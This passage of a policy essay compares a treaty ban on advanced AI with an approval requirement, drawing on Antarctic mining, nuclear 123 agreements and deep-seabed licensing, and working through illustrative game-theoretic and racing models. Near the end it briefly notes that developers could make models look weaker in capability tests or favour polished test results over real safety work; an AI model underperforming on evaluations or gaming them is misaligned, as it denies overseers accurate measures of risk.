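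An approval requirement for AI could have the same gap if it were a condition on the sale of American chips, because it would not cover a company that trained its models on Chinese chips. A ban limited to a party's territory would not cover a company that rented a data centre in another country.

The Emirates gave up little, because it had no enrichment industry and a country with a few reactors can buy fuel on the world market more cheaply than it can make it. In return it gained American trust at a time of alarm over Iran's centrifuges, and it now runs four South Korean reactors. It may also ask to renegotiate its terms if the United States gives another Middle Eastern country more favourable ones. One exception in the region could therefore undo the ban that the United States holds up as its model.

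### How Saudi Arabia and South Korea bargained

Saudi Arabia has been discussing a 123 agreement since 2012 and has refused to make the Emirati promise. The 2015 deal with Iran made the American position harder to defend, because it let Iran enrich uranium to 3.67%. That year Prince Turki al-Faisal, a former Saudi intelligence chief, said the kingdom would want whatever Iran got. In January 2025 the Saudi energy minister announced his country would enrich uranium and sell it.

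In November 2025 the United States and Saudi Arabia declared the negotiations complete. A Trump administration report to Congress, which became public in February 2026, described extra safeguards for sensitive activities, including enrichment, which implied that the agreement would not ban it. American negotiators had wanted a ban, but Saudi Arabia could threaten to buy its reactors from Russia or China, neither of which makes buyers renounce enrichment. An AI treaty that relied on access to chips as leverage would have the same weakness once a second supplier could match the first.

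An ordinary 123 agreement takes effect after Congress has been in session for about 90 days, unless both houses pass a resolution against it, and the president can veto that resolution. Silence from Congress therefore counts as consent, as silence does under the German rule.

South Korea already needed American approval to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and it has spent years trying to get that approval. It operates 26 reactors but imports all its enriched uranium. It also resents the better terms given to Japan, which got American consent in advance for both activities in a 1988 agreement. The United States had a reason to be more careful with South Korea, whose scientists had secretly enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000, some of it to 77%.

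Under a compromise that the United States and South Korea reached in 2015, South Korea may enrich American uranium to below 20% if the two governments agree in writing after consultations in a joint commission. For ten years the United States gave no such consent. In November 2025 it declared that it supported "the process that will lead to" enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea for civilian purposes, but left the terms to later talks. The same document included South Korea's promise to invest $350 billion in the United States.

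Centrifuges had not changed between 2015 and 2025, so the shift in the American position probably had more to do with the alliance and the money than with the risk of a bomb. Letting one government that also sells the technology act as the approving body is dangerous because it can reward friends and trade its consent for unrelated favours. Still, the South Korean case shows that an approval requirement can hold back a rich and capable ally for a decade without the humiliation of a permanent ban.

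These agreements are limited evidence of which clause works better, because comparing them mainly shows what each country wanted in the first place. The Emirates has kept its promise not to enrich uranium for 17 years, but countries that accept a ban tend to have little use for enrichment or badly need American goodwill. Countries with enrichment ambitions hold out for an approval requirement or for no restriction.

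### The International Seabed Authority

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea set up a simple approval requirement for deep-sea mining. Companies need a contract from the International Seabed Authority, an organisation in Jamaica with about 170 member states that the convention created, to mine in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. No country owns this part of the Pacific floor, which lies between Mexico and Hawaii and is scattered with potato-sized lumps of rock that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese.

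The Authority has granted exploration contracts since 2001, and about 30 are in force. Alberts and Alegría report in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that no company has yet applied to the Authority for permission to mine commercially, and that no one mines the deep seabed on a commercial scale anywhere.

The voting rules would favour an applicant. A commission of experts examines each plan and makes a recommendation to the Council, which has 36 members in four voting chambers. If the experts recommend approval, the Council can refuse only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in every chamber. Three of the chambers have four members each, so two states in one of them could save a plan that the other 34 opposed. Under the Antarctic convention, by contrast, one state could prevent mining. If the Council takes no decision within 60 days, the plan normally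 counts as approved.

The Council also has to adopt regulations for commercial mining by consensus, so any single member can block them. The drafters foresaw this and let a state whose company intends to apply demand that the Council finish the regulations within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" an application. Lawyers disagree about whether these words oblige it to approve.

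Nauru, a Pacific island state, made this demand in June 2021 on behalf of a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The Council missed the July 2023 deadline for adopting regulations and still has not adopted them. As Alberts and Alegría report, 46 countries have called for a halt because of possible damage to the ocean, gaps in the research and the missing rules. In effect, they want to turn the approval requirement into a ban, at least for a time. They have not won a vote for a moratorium, but the lack of regulations has had much of the same effect.

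An AI council that needed consensus to define "adequate safety" could end up in the same position, because a few members could stop all approvals by never agreeing on a definition. Supporters of a ban might welcome that. But a developer whose application gets no answer for years has a strong reason to look for another route, as The Metals Company did when it turned to the US government.

### The American permits

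The United States has never joined the Law of the Sea Convention, although the other states tried to bring it in. In 1994 they rewrote the mining rules, largely to meet the objections of the United States and other industrial countries, and reserved a seat on the Council for the world's largest economy. The American government signed the revised rules, but the Senate never approved them.

A 1980 US law lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license companies to mine in international waters. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to speed up its reviews, and The Metals Company applied within days through its American subsidiary. In January 2026 NOAA began letting companies apply for an exploration licence and a commercial recovery permit together.

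By the end of September 2026, NOAA had certified an exploration application from the subsidiary, finding that it met the legal requirements to go forward. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) calls this the first such certification since Trump took office. The Center and another conservation group are suing NOAA because it published none of the relevant documents, including studies of the likely effects. *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (Schuler, 2026) reports that another applicant, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., cleared an early step in June.

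NOAA expects to decide by mid-December whether to certify The Metals Company's joint application for exploration and commercial mining, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Certification would not be a permit. PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026) explains that the agency would next prepare an environmental impact statement and take more public comments.

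The outcome seems less open than that procedure suggests. Van Dyke reports in *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months* that Erik Noble, a NOAA under-secretary, told an industry conference in Japan that the first commercial permit would come within 12 months. Noble also stressed that NOAA belongs to the Department of Commerce and has a mandate to facilitate business. Promising a permit before the review has finished gives critics good reason to doubt the review, even if the environmental standards remain in place, as Noble said.

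Alberts and Alegría found that, in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the areas companies hold or have applied for under American law equal about half the area the Authority has designated for mining in 25 years. Some of these areas overlap with the Authority's contracts, and others with areas it has reserved for future mining and for the benefit of developing countries. Two companies could therefore hold valid permits from different bodies for the same patch of seabed.

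The American government argues that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, like fishing or navigation, which a state must exercise with reasonable regard for others. Members of the convention reply that nobody may acquire rights to this seabed except through the Authority. Since the United States is not a party, the members would have to show that this rule has become customary law and that the United States did not exempt itself by objecting from the start.

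The members have better legal means against the companies. The Metals Company is Canadian, and its partner Allseas, which built its mining system, has its headquarters in Switzerland. Canada and Switzerland belong to the convention, so they have duties regarding what their companies do on the international seabed. They could order the companies to stay away, and other members could refuse to receive the ore in their ports. An AI treaty could similarly reach developers in non-party states through their suppliers, engineers and customers in member states.

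The United States could have ignored a ban as easily as it has ignored the Authority, because it would have been a party to neither. A ban also applies only within the jurisdiction of whoever enacts it. Guam outlawed seabed mining in June 2026, but The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) notes that the law covers only the first three miles from shore, and the federal government has been considering mining leases further out.

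A ban might have made a difference earlier, however. The Metals Company surveyed its areas for years under the Authority's exploration contracts, and it can now use what it learned to apply for permission elsewhere. This fits Evans's warning that permission for the early stages creates an industry that wants the later ones. The example is not conclusive, because NOAA had licensed exploration under American law as early as 1984, a decade before the Authority existed. The lesson for an AI treaty is to be careful about approving projects that stop just short of the forbidden system, because a developer could take the staff, data and partly trained model to a country with looser oversight.

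### How far the analogies go

Advanced AI differs from all three cases in ways that affect how well either clause would work.

| Activity | Commercial value | Who could do it | How visible it is | Harm from one violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic mining | None proven | A few rich states | High | Lasting damage to one area |
| Uranium enrichment | Moderate, since fuel is for sale | More than a dozen states | Medium: plants can be secret | Possibly enough material for a bomb |
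| Deep-seabed mining | Uncertain | Some twenty contractors and a few newcomers | High | Lasting damage to one area |
| Training advanced AI | Very high | A few developers now, more as costs fall | Depends on access to data centres | Possibly catastrophe |

AI differs most from Antarctic and seabed minerals in its commercial value. States banned Antarctic mining when no company was making money from it or had a realistic plan to. The value of seabed mining is also uncertain. PJ Media points out that the $16 trillion promoters cite for the seabed's metals is a 2019 estimate for a vast region, of which The Metals Company has applied for one part, and that it leaves out the cost of raising and processing the ore. AI companies already sell their products to a large part of the world, and each new model earns more than the last. Pressure from an industry without any commercial production has strained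 the Seabed Authority, so an AI treaty would probably face far more pressure, whichever clause it contains.

A small group can agree on a treaty more easily. AI looks favourable in this respect, because a treaty between the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers. But the group also has to stay small. An Antarctic mine will always need ships and icebreakers, and a seabed mine needs machines that work under four kilometres of water. But better algorithms may, within a few years, let developers build forbidden AI systems that they are too small to build today.

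Mining is easy to detect because satellite images show a drilling rig on the ice or a ship that stays over the same patch of ocean for months, and its purpose is fairly obvious. Enrichment is the better comparison for AI. A centrifuge plant fits inside an ordinary building or a mountain. Iran built two in secret. An exiled opposition group revealed the one at Natanz in 2002, and the American, British and French governments revealed the one at Fordow in 2009. A large data centre is at least as conspicuous as a centrifuge plant, but from outside, one used for a forbidden training run looks much like one that answers customers' questions.

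How much cheating a treaty can tolerate depends on how much harm a single violation would do. If the chance that somebody breaks a ban is 2% each year, the chance of at least one violation over 50 years is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. That would be acceptable for the ban on mining in Antarctica, where one illegal mine would spoil one valley and the other states could have it closed, but not for a ban on superintelligence if advocates of the ban are right about the danger. To keep the risk over 50 years below 1%, the yearly chance would have to be under about 0.02%, a hundred times lower. None of the older treaties has had to meet such a standard, and their records are too short to show whether any of them could.

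A violator's gains are also harder to undo with AI. Inspectors can seal a mine or dismantle a centrifuge, and South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons and let inspectors verify that it had. Once someone has copied a trained model to a hidden computer, closing the data centre that produced the model does not remove the copy.

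## How each clause changes the incentives of states and developers

A treaty on advanced AI will last only if its members expect to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models AI development as a game in which each player can give up some caution for a better chance of winning. The same approach works for a treaty, and in the simplest version two states each make one choice.

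### A game between two states

Suppose states A and B can each build superintelligence or refrain. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative.

| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gains a point by building, and B is in the same position. Both therefore build and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if neither built. Refraining alone achieves little. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

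Now add a treaty with inspections. Let *d* be the probability that the other parties catch a cheater in time to stop it, and let a caught cheater end up with −*F*. If B complies, A expects 4(1 − *d*) − *dF* from cheating and 3 from complying, so cheating pays if

4(1 − *d*) − *dF* > 3, or equivalently *F* < 1/*d* − 4.

| Probability of detection, *d* | Cheating pays if *F* is below |
|---|---|
| 5% | 16 |
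| 10% | 6 |
| 20% | 1 |
| 25% or more | Never pays |

These results depend heavily on the payoff from building alone. If it were 40 instead of 4, a 20% chance of detection would deter A only if *F* were at least 145. A state that expects superintelligence to bring permanent dominance is therefore very hard to deter with sanctions.

The probability *d* is the product of the success rates at three steps. If inspectors find 60% of secret projects, can prove a breach in half of those cases and stop two-thirds of the proven projects in time, *d* is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.67, or 0.2. A ban mainly helps with proof, because the accused state has no permit to argue about. If arguments about permits lowered *d* from 0.2 to 0.15, *F* would have to rise from 1 to about 2.7 to deter A.

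The choice of clause has less effect on *F*. Sanctions hurt as much under a ban as under an approval requirement. An approving body can also refuse a cheater's later applications, but that threat deters only a state that hopes to apply.

An approval requirement also changes the payoff from complying, because a project may go ahead lawfully. Suppose the council approves A's project with probability *a* and B's with probability *b*, and an approved project gives its owner 4 and the other state 0. A's expected payoff from complying is then 3(1 − *a* − *b*) + 4*a*, or 3 + *a* − 3*b*. If both probabilities are 10%, this is 2.8, which is less than A gets under a ban. At *d* = 0.2, A would then cheat unless *F* were at least 2.

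Suppose instead that the two states share every approved project and get 5 each. Complying is then worth 3.4, and A has no reason to cheat at *d* = 0.2, whatever the penalty. An approval requirement can therefore make a treaty more stable or less stable than a ban would, depending on who benefits from the approved projects. A state with a veto can protect itself by refusing any project that leaves it worse off, but most states would not have a veto.

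### If building is dangerous to the builder

Many advocates of a ban think that superintelligence would kill its builder along with everyone else. Let *x* be the probability that it does, and −*L* the builder's payoff if so. Without inspections, building alone is worth 4(1 − *x*) − *xL*. This is the earlier formula with *x* in place of *d* and *L* in place of *F*, so the table above also applies here. At *x* = 5%, building is worthwhile only if *L* is below 16, and at 25% or more it is never worthwhile.

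*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that some state might be reckless enough to build advanced AI if it had a 95% chance of bringing great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. It argues that the real odds are far worse, and that leaders who understood them would want a treaty out of fear for their own lives.

Experts are less certain. In a 2023 survey that MIRI's draft cites, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. If the chance is 10%, a state has reason to refrain if it puts *L* at 6 or more. Most governments surely would put it that high on a scale where losing the race counts as 0. But a leader who expects to lose a war may value the present situation at less than 3, and might gamble.

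Fear can also fail to restrain a state that expects its rival to build anyway. With *x* = 30% and *L* = 5, building alone is worth 1.3 to A, less than mutual restraint, so A refrains if it trusts B to refrain. If B builds, staying out is worth −1.5 to A. A will join the race if it believes its own project adds no further danger, because joining is then worth −0.8. If A believes its project adds an independent 30% risk, joining is worth about −2.1 and A stays out. A state that would join needs reassurance about its rival more than the threat of punishment, and inspections can provide that reassurance under either clause.

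*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on states that believe superintelligence is dangerous to deter a leader who disagrees. If the United States, China, Russia and other powers all treated an attempt to build it as a threat to their survival, few leaders would take the risk. The text also points out that North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons. That is only partly reassuring, because North Korea built them despite heavy pressure not to, and a superintelligence might do damage without anyone deciding to use it.

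A government's estimate of *x* will also influence which clause it wants. If its estimate is 5%, it would probably want some way to get permission. If its estimate is close to 100%, it would regard every approval as a fatal mistake, and would accept an approving body only if it could veto approvals itself.

### The racing model

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. The number *e* measures enmity, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

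Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and beating a rival is worth *se* to it. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

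More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. The table gives the probability of a disaster for *μ* = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

An approving body could reduce the number of teams and set a minimum level of safety. If it admitted two of five hostile teams, the risk in the third column would fall from 80% to 50%. If it could also enforce a minimum safety level of 0.9, both teams would choose exactly 0.9, and the risk would fall to 10%.

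A ban leaves no lawful teams, so the remaining risk comes from cheats. Suppose a cheat is as careless as the two unregulated teams, with a 50% chance of disaster, and that under the approval requirement there is a 5% chance that someone cheats. If nobody cheats, an approved project goes ahead with a 10% chance of disaster. The total risk under the approval requirement is then 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 12%. A ban would be more dangerous only if it raised the chance of cheating above 24%, nearly five times the 5% assumed under approval. This comparison ignores the benefits of a successful system, which supporters of approval would want to include.

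The last column of the table shows that knowing the other teams' capabilities raises the risk in every row, because a leader who sees a rival close behind has reason to cut back on safety. An approval requirement spreads more of this knowledge than a ban, since applicants have to explain what they are about to build. If the treaty then collapsed, the parties would race knowing much more about one another.

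Companies already release some information about their models' performance. In its post *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI said it had decided to publish its models' perplexity over time, despite the competitive sensitivity. Publishing these figures could encourage racing, but states and companies need a common measure before they can agree on a limit. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and more trust could reduce enmity.

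### Who gains from a ban, and who from a veto

A ban on further systems lets everyone keep the systems they have, which favours whoever has the best ones. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5×10²⁴, both above the threshold for MIRI's ban. Their developers could keep using them, but an Indian company that had not yet trained such a model would never be allowed to. India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty on similar grounds, because the treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids the other parties to acquire them. The objection is weaker for these two models because anyone can download them, whereas the best American models are kept private by their developers.

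The leaders in AI would also lose something under a ban. MIRI's draft lists the American technological lead among the things its agreement would give up. The United States would keep its advantage in existing products but lose any chance of reaching superintelligence first. A ban might therefore appeal more to a government that expected to come second in the race than to one that expected to win.

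According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei considers stopping AI development neither viable nor desirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not develop more advanced AI first. If a ban worked, no authoritarian state would develop it at all. His argument is therefore strongest against a ban that he expects China to evade, and it does not apply to a proposal whose inspections would catch China breaking the ban.

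An approval requirement gives bargaining power to whoever can refuse. Suppose an American project is worth $500 billion to the United States and China holds a veto. The United States would be better off paying any price below $500 billion than losing the project. If the two governments split the gain evenly, China would receive something worth $250 billion for its consent, perhaps access to the model or an end to restrictions on chips. If a third state also had a veto and all three split the gain equally, each would get about $167 billion.

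A veto is valuable in itself. States would compete for seats on the council, and existing members would have a reason to keep new ones out. The seats could become more important to negotiators than the safety test, much as the United States and South Korea mixed enrichment rights with talks about investment. A ban leads to less of this bargaining because nobody regularly grants permission, although any state whose consent is needed to lift the ban could still demand concessions in return.

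A state with no prospect of a seat on the council may prefer a ban. It cannot build a superintelligence anyway, and under an approval requirement it would have no part in the council's negotiations over projects that affect its safety.

### Reasons to join or hold out

Most states could neither build an advanced system soon nor stop others from building one. They would weigh the cost of membership against the benefits. MIRI notes that members have to pay for monitoring non-members, and that this burden is heaviest at the start, when few members share the work of watching many states. Small countries have fewer intelligence services to contribute and would find the cost hardest to bear. The founding members would therefore need to pay for much of the early monitoring.

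Companies also influence whether a state joins the treaty. MIRI warns that firms outside the treaty could undercut firms that pay to comply, and that the disadvantaged firms would lobby their governments not to join. A firm close to superintelligence has an even stronger reason to lobby, since it would collect the profits but could never pay for the damage if everyone died. One country's reluctance to join could then spread to others.

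The coalition's control of AI chips, however, gives states a reason to join under either clause, as long as the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands are members. Nvidia and other American companies design most of these chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. A state that stayed out would lose access to the chips and to the machines needed to make them.

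Forethought's proposal for a joint project would also give 10% of the equity to non-member countries in good standing, half of it in equal shares and half by population. If 150 countries qualified and the project were worth $500 billion, each equal share would be worth about $167 million, which could be a very large sum for a Pacific island state.

Under the same formula, a country that could build its own system would receive much less relative to its size. A country with 17% of the population, which is roughly China's share of the world population, would receive about 0.9% of the equity, or $4.4 billion. China would be very unlikely to give up an independent programme for that. Restricted access to the project's models and a promise not to use AI against its sovereignty might matter more to China, but it would have to trust an organisation in which the United States held most of the votes.

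An approval requirement can give states that want to build more advanced AI a stronger reason to join the treaty than a ban does, if only members may apply for approval. These states give up the freedom to build immediately but gain a lawful way to build later. A ban offers them only the assurance that their rivals will stop too. That may be enough for a state that fears it is losing the race, but a state that thinks it can win has more reason to reject a ban.

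### What a small chance of approval is worth to a developer

Suppose a company would earn $500 billion from a system that it needs approval to build. If the chance of approval is 5%, being ready to build is worth 0.05 × $500 billion, or $25 billion. Even a 0.5% chance is worth $2.5 billion. The company can justify spending up to these amounts on staff, data centres and other preparation, even though it will probably never get approval.

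For comparison, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. That valuation includes its current products, but it suggests that a $500 billion prize is not absurd and that a leading company could afford the $25 billion.

The value of a chance at approval depends on when and how often the council decides. If the council will decide once, in five years, and the company could earn 10% a year on its money elsewhere, the $25 billion is worth only about $15.5 billion today. But if the company has a new 5% chance every year, it can justify spending up to $25 billion a year for as long as that continues. A council that kept reconsidering rejected applications would therefore keep more companies waiting than one that gave final answers.

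Waiting still has some value under a ban, because governments might lift it. The 0.5% chance could apply to a company that hopes for an amendment, but that company would have to share the market with every competitor, since lifting the ban would admit them all. If ten companies expected equal shares, each could justify spending only $250 million on readiness. The expected value of waiting is therefore usually much lower under a ban than under an approval requirement, unless investors expect the ban to be brief.

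### Idle capacity and breakout

Companies that are waiting for approval still have the means to build advanced AI without it. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about twelve days on 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, nearly four months on 10,000 chips, and over three years on 1,000. If other states need a month to confirm a violation and respond, they can interrupt the run on 10,000 chips, but the run on 100,000 will finish before they act.

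Readiness therefore lowers *d* in the two-state game, and it also tempts governments, which could take over a company's chips and staff during a crisis. MIRI expects that a state might rush to build superintelligence if it thought it could finish before others stopped it.

A ban would also leave much of the hardware for a breakout in place if it let companies keep running their existing models for customers. Few of the chips would sit idle, and customers would pay for them. The clauses differ more in their effect on the training teams, which bring in no revenue while they wait. Under a ban that investors expect to last, companies would probably move those people to other work, and some of their skills would fade.

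MIRI's drafters considered decommissioning existing chips and the factories that make them. A state that wanted to break out of the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild. The drafters decided against it because they wanted people to keep the benefits of current AI. They rely instead on inspections to warn of a breakout, which makes sense only if the inspectors work quickly.

### Lobbying, relocation and work just under the line

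If approval is worth $500 billion to a company, each additional percentage point in its chance of approval is worth $5 billion. The company would therefore spend heavily on former regulators, friendly experts and advertising, even if they improved its chances only slightly. It would also keep the whole benefit, since the approval covers only its own project. Lifting a ban would help competitors too, so each company has a reason to let the others pay for the lobbying. Companies might still share the costs through a trade association, and they would lobby hardest before governments adopted the ban.

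A costly approval process can protect the leading developers. If proving safety costs $1 billion, a large company spends 0.2% of a $500 billion prize, while a small one may be unable to raise the money. According to UA.News, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of seeking this kind of regulatory capture. The economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees with the critics. He argues that capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas the public is watching AI regulation closely. His argument is more convincing for the law that sets up an approving body than for the body's later technical decisions, which the public is less likely to follow.

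Chip makers have different interests from developers. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, rejects the call for a slowdown, and fewer new models would mean fewer orders for his company. He would presumably accept an approval requirement more readily than a ban, since companies waiting for permission still buy chips.

The value of waiting also affects whether a company moves abroad. Suppose completing the project is worth $500 billion and relocating to a non-party costs $10 billion. A company that expects $25 billion from waiting at home would move only if it had more than a 7% chance of completing the project abroad. If a ban had reduced the value of waiting to $2.5 billion, a 2.5% chance would be enough. An approval requirement therefore discourages companies that hope for approval from moving, at least until the council refuses them.

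Even a few researchers who moved abroad could make a large difference to a small foreign programme. MIRI proposes that the coalition fund former AI developers to do safer research, which would also make it more expensive for a rogue state to hire them. This funding would be especially useful under a ban, because the developers would have lost their old jobs.

Developers would also train models just below any compute limit. Under a ban at 10²⁴ operations, the best lawful model is one trained with slightly fewer, so every competitor aims for that amount. An approval requirement has the same effect just below the threshold where it starts to apply. If applying to the council costs $20 million and takes six months, a developer that expects to gain $10 million from a larger training run will stay below the threshold.

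Limits on computation also make better algorithms more valuable, because a company barred from buying more computation can still use what it has more efficiently. This makes the research restrictions in MIRI's draft harder to maintain. Amodei prefers thresholds based on capability to caps on computing power, according to Diario TI. Capability thresholds would remove the advantage of an efficient training run just under the cap, but would give companies a reason to make their models look weaker in tests.

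### Does a ban remove the reason for safety research?

Supporters of an approval requirement can argue that companies will not pay to make a system safe if no evidence could ever get it approved. This is partly right. If approval is worth $500 billion to a company, solving a safety problem that raises its chance of approval from 5% to 10% is worth $25 billion, and the company keeps the gain. Under a ban, the same solution might persuade governments to relax the treaty, but competitors would benefit as much as the company that paid for it.

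Under an approval requirement, developers benefit from doing whatever impresses the approving body. Scholefield and colleagues point out that nobody can anticipate every dangerous capability or every way AI could cause harm. A company would have little financial reason to study a danger that the tests did not cover, and some reason not to mention it. If spending $1 billion on making test results look better raised the chance of approval by three percentage points, and spending $1 billion on basic safety research raised it by one, the company would fund the test results first, even if both were profitable.

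Companies also have reasons unrelated to approval for doing safety research. They sell their existing models to customers who dislike accidents, and they compete for staff. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Amodei's account of asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Amodei writes that other companies then almost always became more interested in the practice. The blogger likes this effect but thinks Anthropic's own standard is still woefully inadequate, and that the company speeds up the race to superintelligence while trying to set an example.

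Researchers would still have models to study under a ban. In his September essay, Amodei called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well, according to The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He believed that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment, which means making AI behave as people intend. He was arguing for a slower pace, but his point also supports a ban that leaves existing models available to researchers.

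The harder objection to a ban is that some safety problems may appear only in systems more capable than today's. In its draft, MIRI expects far tougher alignment problems in advanced systems, where people might be unable to recover from a failure. Under a ban, researchers could prepare for these problems but could not test their solutions on those systems. Opponents of the ban see this as leaving the research incomplete, while MIRI sees it as a reason not to build the systems yet.

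An approval requirement gives companies a stronger financial motive for safety research than a ban does. Under a ban, governments would have to replace that private spending with public funding, which they could do but might easily neglect once the danger seemed distant. Public funders could, however, pay for research on dangers that companies have no commercial reason to examine.

### What companies say they would accept

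Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that, within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development. In doing so, none of them accepted an international ban or approval requirement. Their later statements are more specific but mostly concern what national governments or the industry should do.

Amodei has moved closest to accepting approval by a regulator. In June 2026 he called for binding rules modelled on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration, with technical testing of frontier models. Aircraft makers need that agency's certificate before a new design may carry passengers, so the comparison, taken literally, implies that developers would need approval before releasing a model.

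Amodei's November principles give regulators a power to object. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that authorities could stop the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, under a clear procedure. Amodei would also ban companies from using a much more capable model to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, with an exception for safety work. The responsible agency could extend this ban. If it could do so indefinitely, the ban would come close to an approval requirement for automated AI research.

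OpenAI's post goes further in one respect by accepting that some systems should perhaps never exist. OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control over the future, and thinks every frontier company should be willing to commit to the same. It wants the first capability threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor the models, but OpenAI would again be judging its own models.

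OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's six-week delay are better evidence than the essays because both companies gave something up. Anthropic may extend its delay if its safety work is not good enough by January. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, with more than 100 to follow.

These steps show that a leading company can stop for weeks and survive, but they provide little evidence that it would stop for years. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay, and Diario TI reports that Amodei presents the voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day he announced the delay, although a broker also began recommending them that day. Investors apparently did not think a six-week delay threatened the company's expected profits, but the semi-permanent loss of a $500 billion product would.

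Both companies have a commercial interest in rules that slow everyone equally. OpenAI wants shared standards so that more cautious developers do not fall behind. Such rules would also help the leading developers stay ahead. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that a slowdown would make it easier for investors to see how the companies will become profitable, because each new generation of models costs more. The companies may sincerely fear the technology and still prefer restraint that benefits them.

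Developers also have a legal reason to want governments involved. Competitors that agree among themselves to slow down may be breaking cartel law, and UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. A treaty written into national law would remove most of that doubt under either clause. But a foreign government could then stop a company from building a system that the company's own regulator considered safe, which the companies have not offered to accept.

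## Judging when a system may be built, and how a ban would end

Approving a training run and lifting a ban both require governments or their officials to judge whether a system is safe enough to build. Under an approval requirement, officials face this question at the first application, perhaps within weeks of the treaty taking effect, and the developer has to make the case for a single project. Under a ban, the question may not come up for decades. Whoever wants the ban lifted must then persuade governments about a whole class of systems, most of which nobody has designed yet, but can draw on any safety research done in the meantime.

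The main argument for a ban is that nobody today can judge whether an advanced AI system is safe to build. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and no one can work out from them with any certainty why the model made a choice or how it would act in an unfamiliar situation. Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", The Straits Times reported. An approving body would have to rely on these techniques, so some of its approvals would be mistakes.

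### When approval beats a ban

Suppose developers propose 100 projects, of which 90 are safe and 10 are unsafe. The approving body refuses 20% of the safe projects, so it approves 72, and it approves 10% of the unsafe ones, which is one project. Let *B* be the benefit of one safe system and *L* the loss from one unsafe system. Approval is worth 72*B* − *L* and a ban is worth 0, so approval is better only if *L* is below 72*B*. If the body instead approves half of the unsafe projects, which is five, *L* has to be below 72*B*/5, or 14.4*B*.

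More generally, if a share *s* of the projects is safe, and the body refuses a share *α* of the safe ones and approves a share *β* of the unsafe ones, approval beats a ban if

*L*/*B* < *s*(1 − *α*) / ((1 − *s*)*β*).

The table gives this limit for *α* = 20%.

| Share of projects that are safe | Body approves 1% of unsafe projects | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 720 | 72 | 14.4 |
| 50% | 80 | 8 | 1.6 |
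| 10% | 8.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

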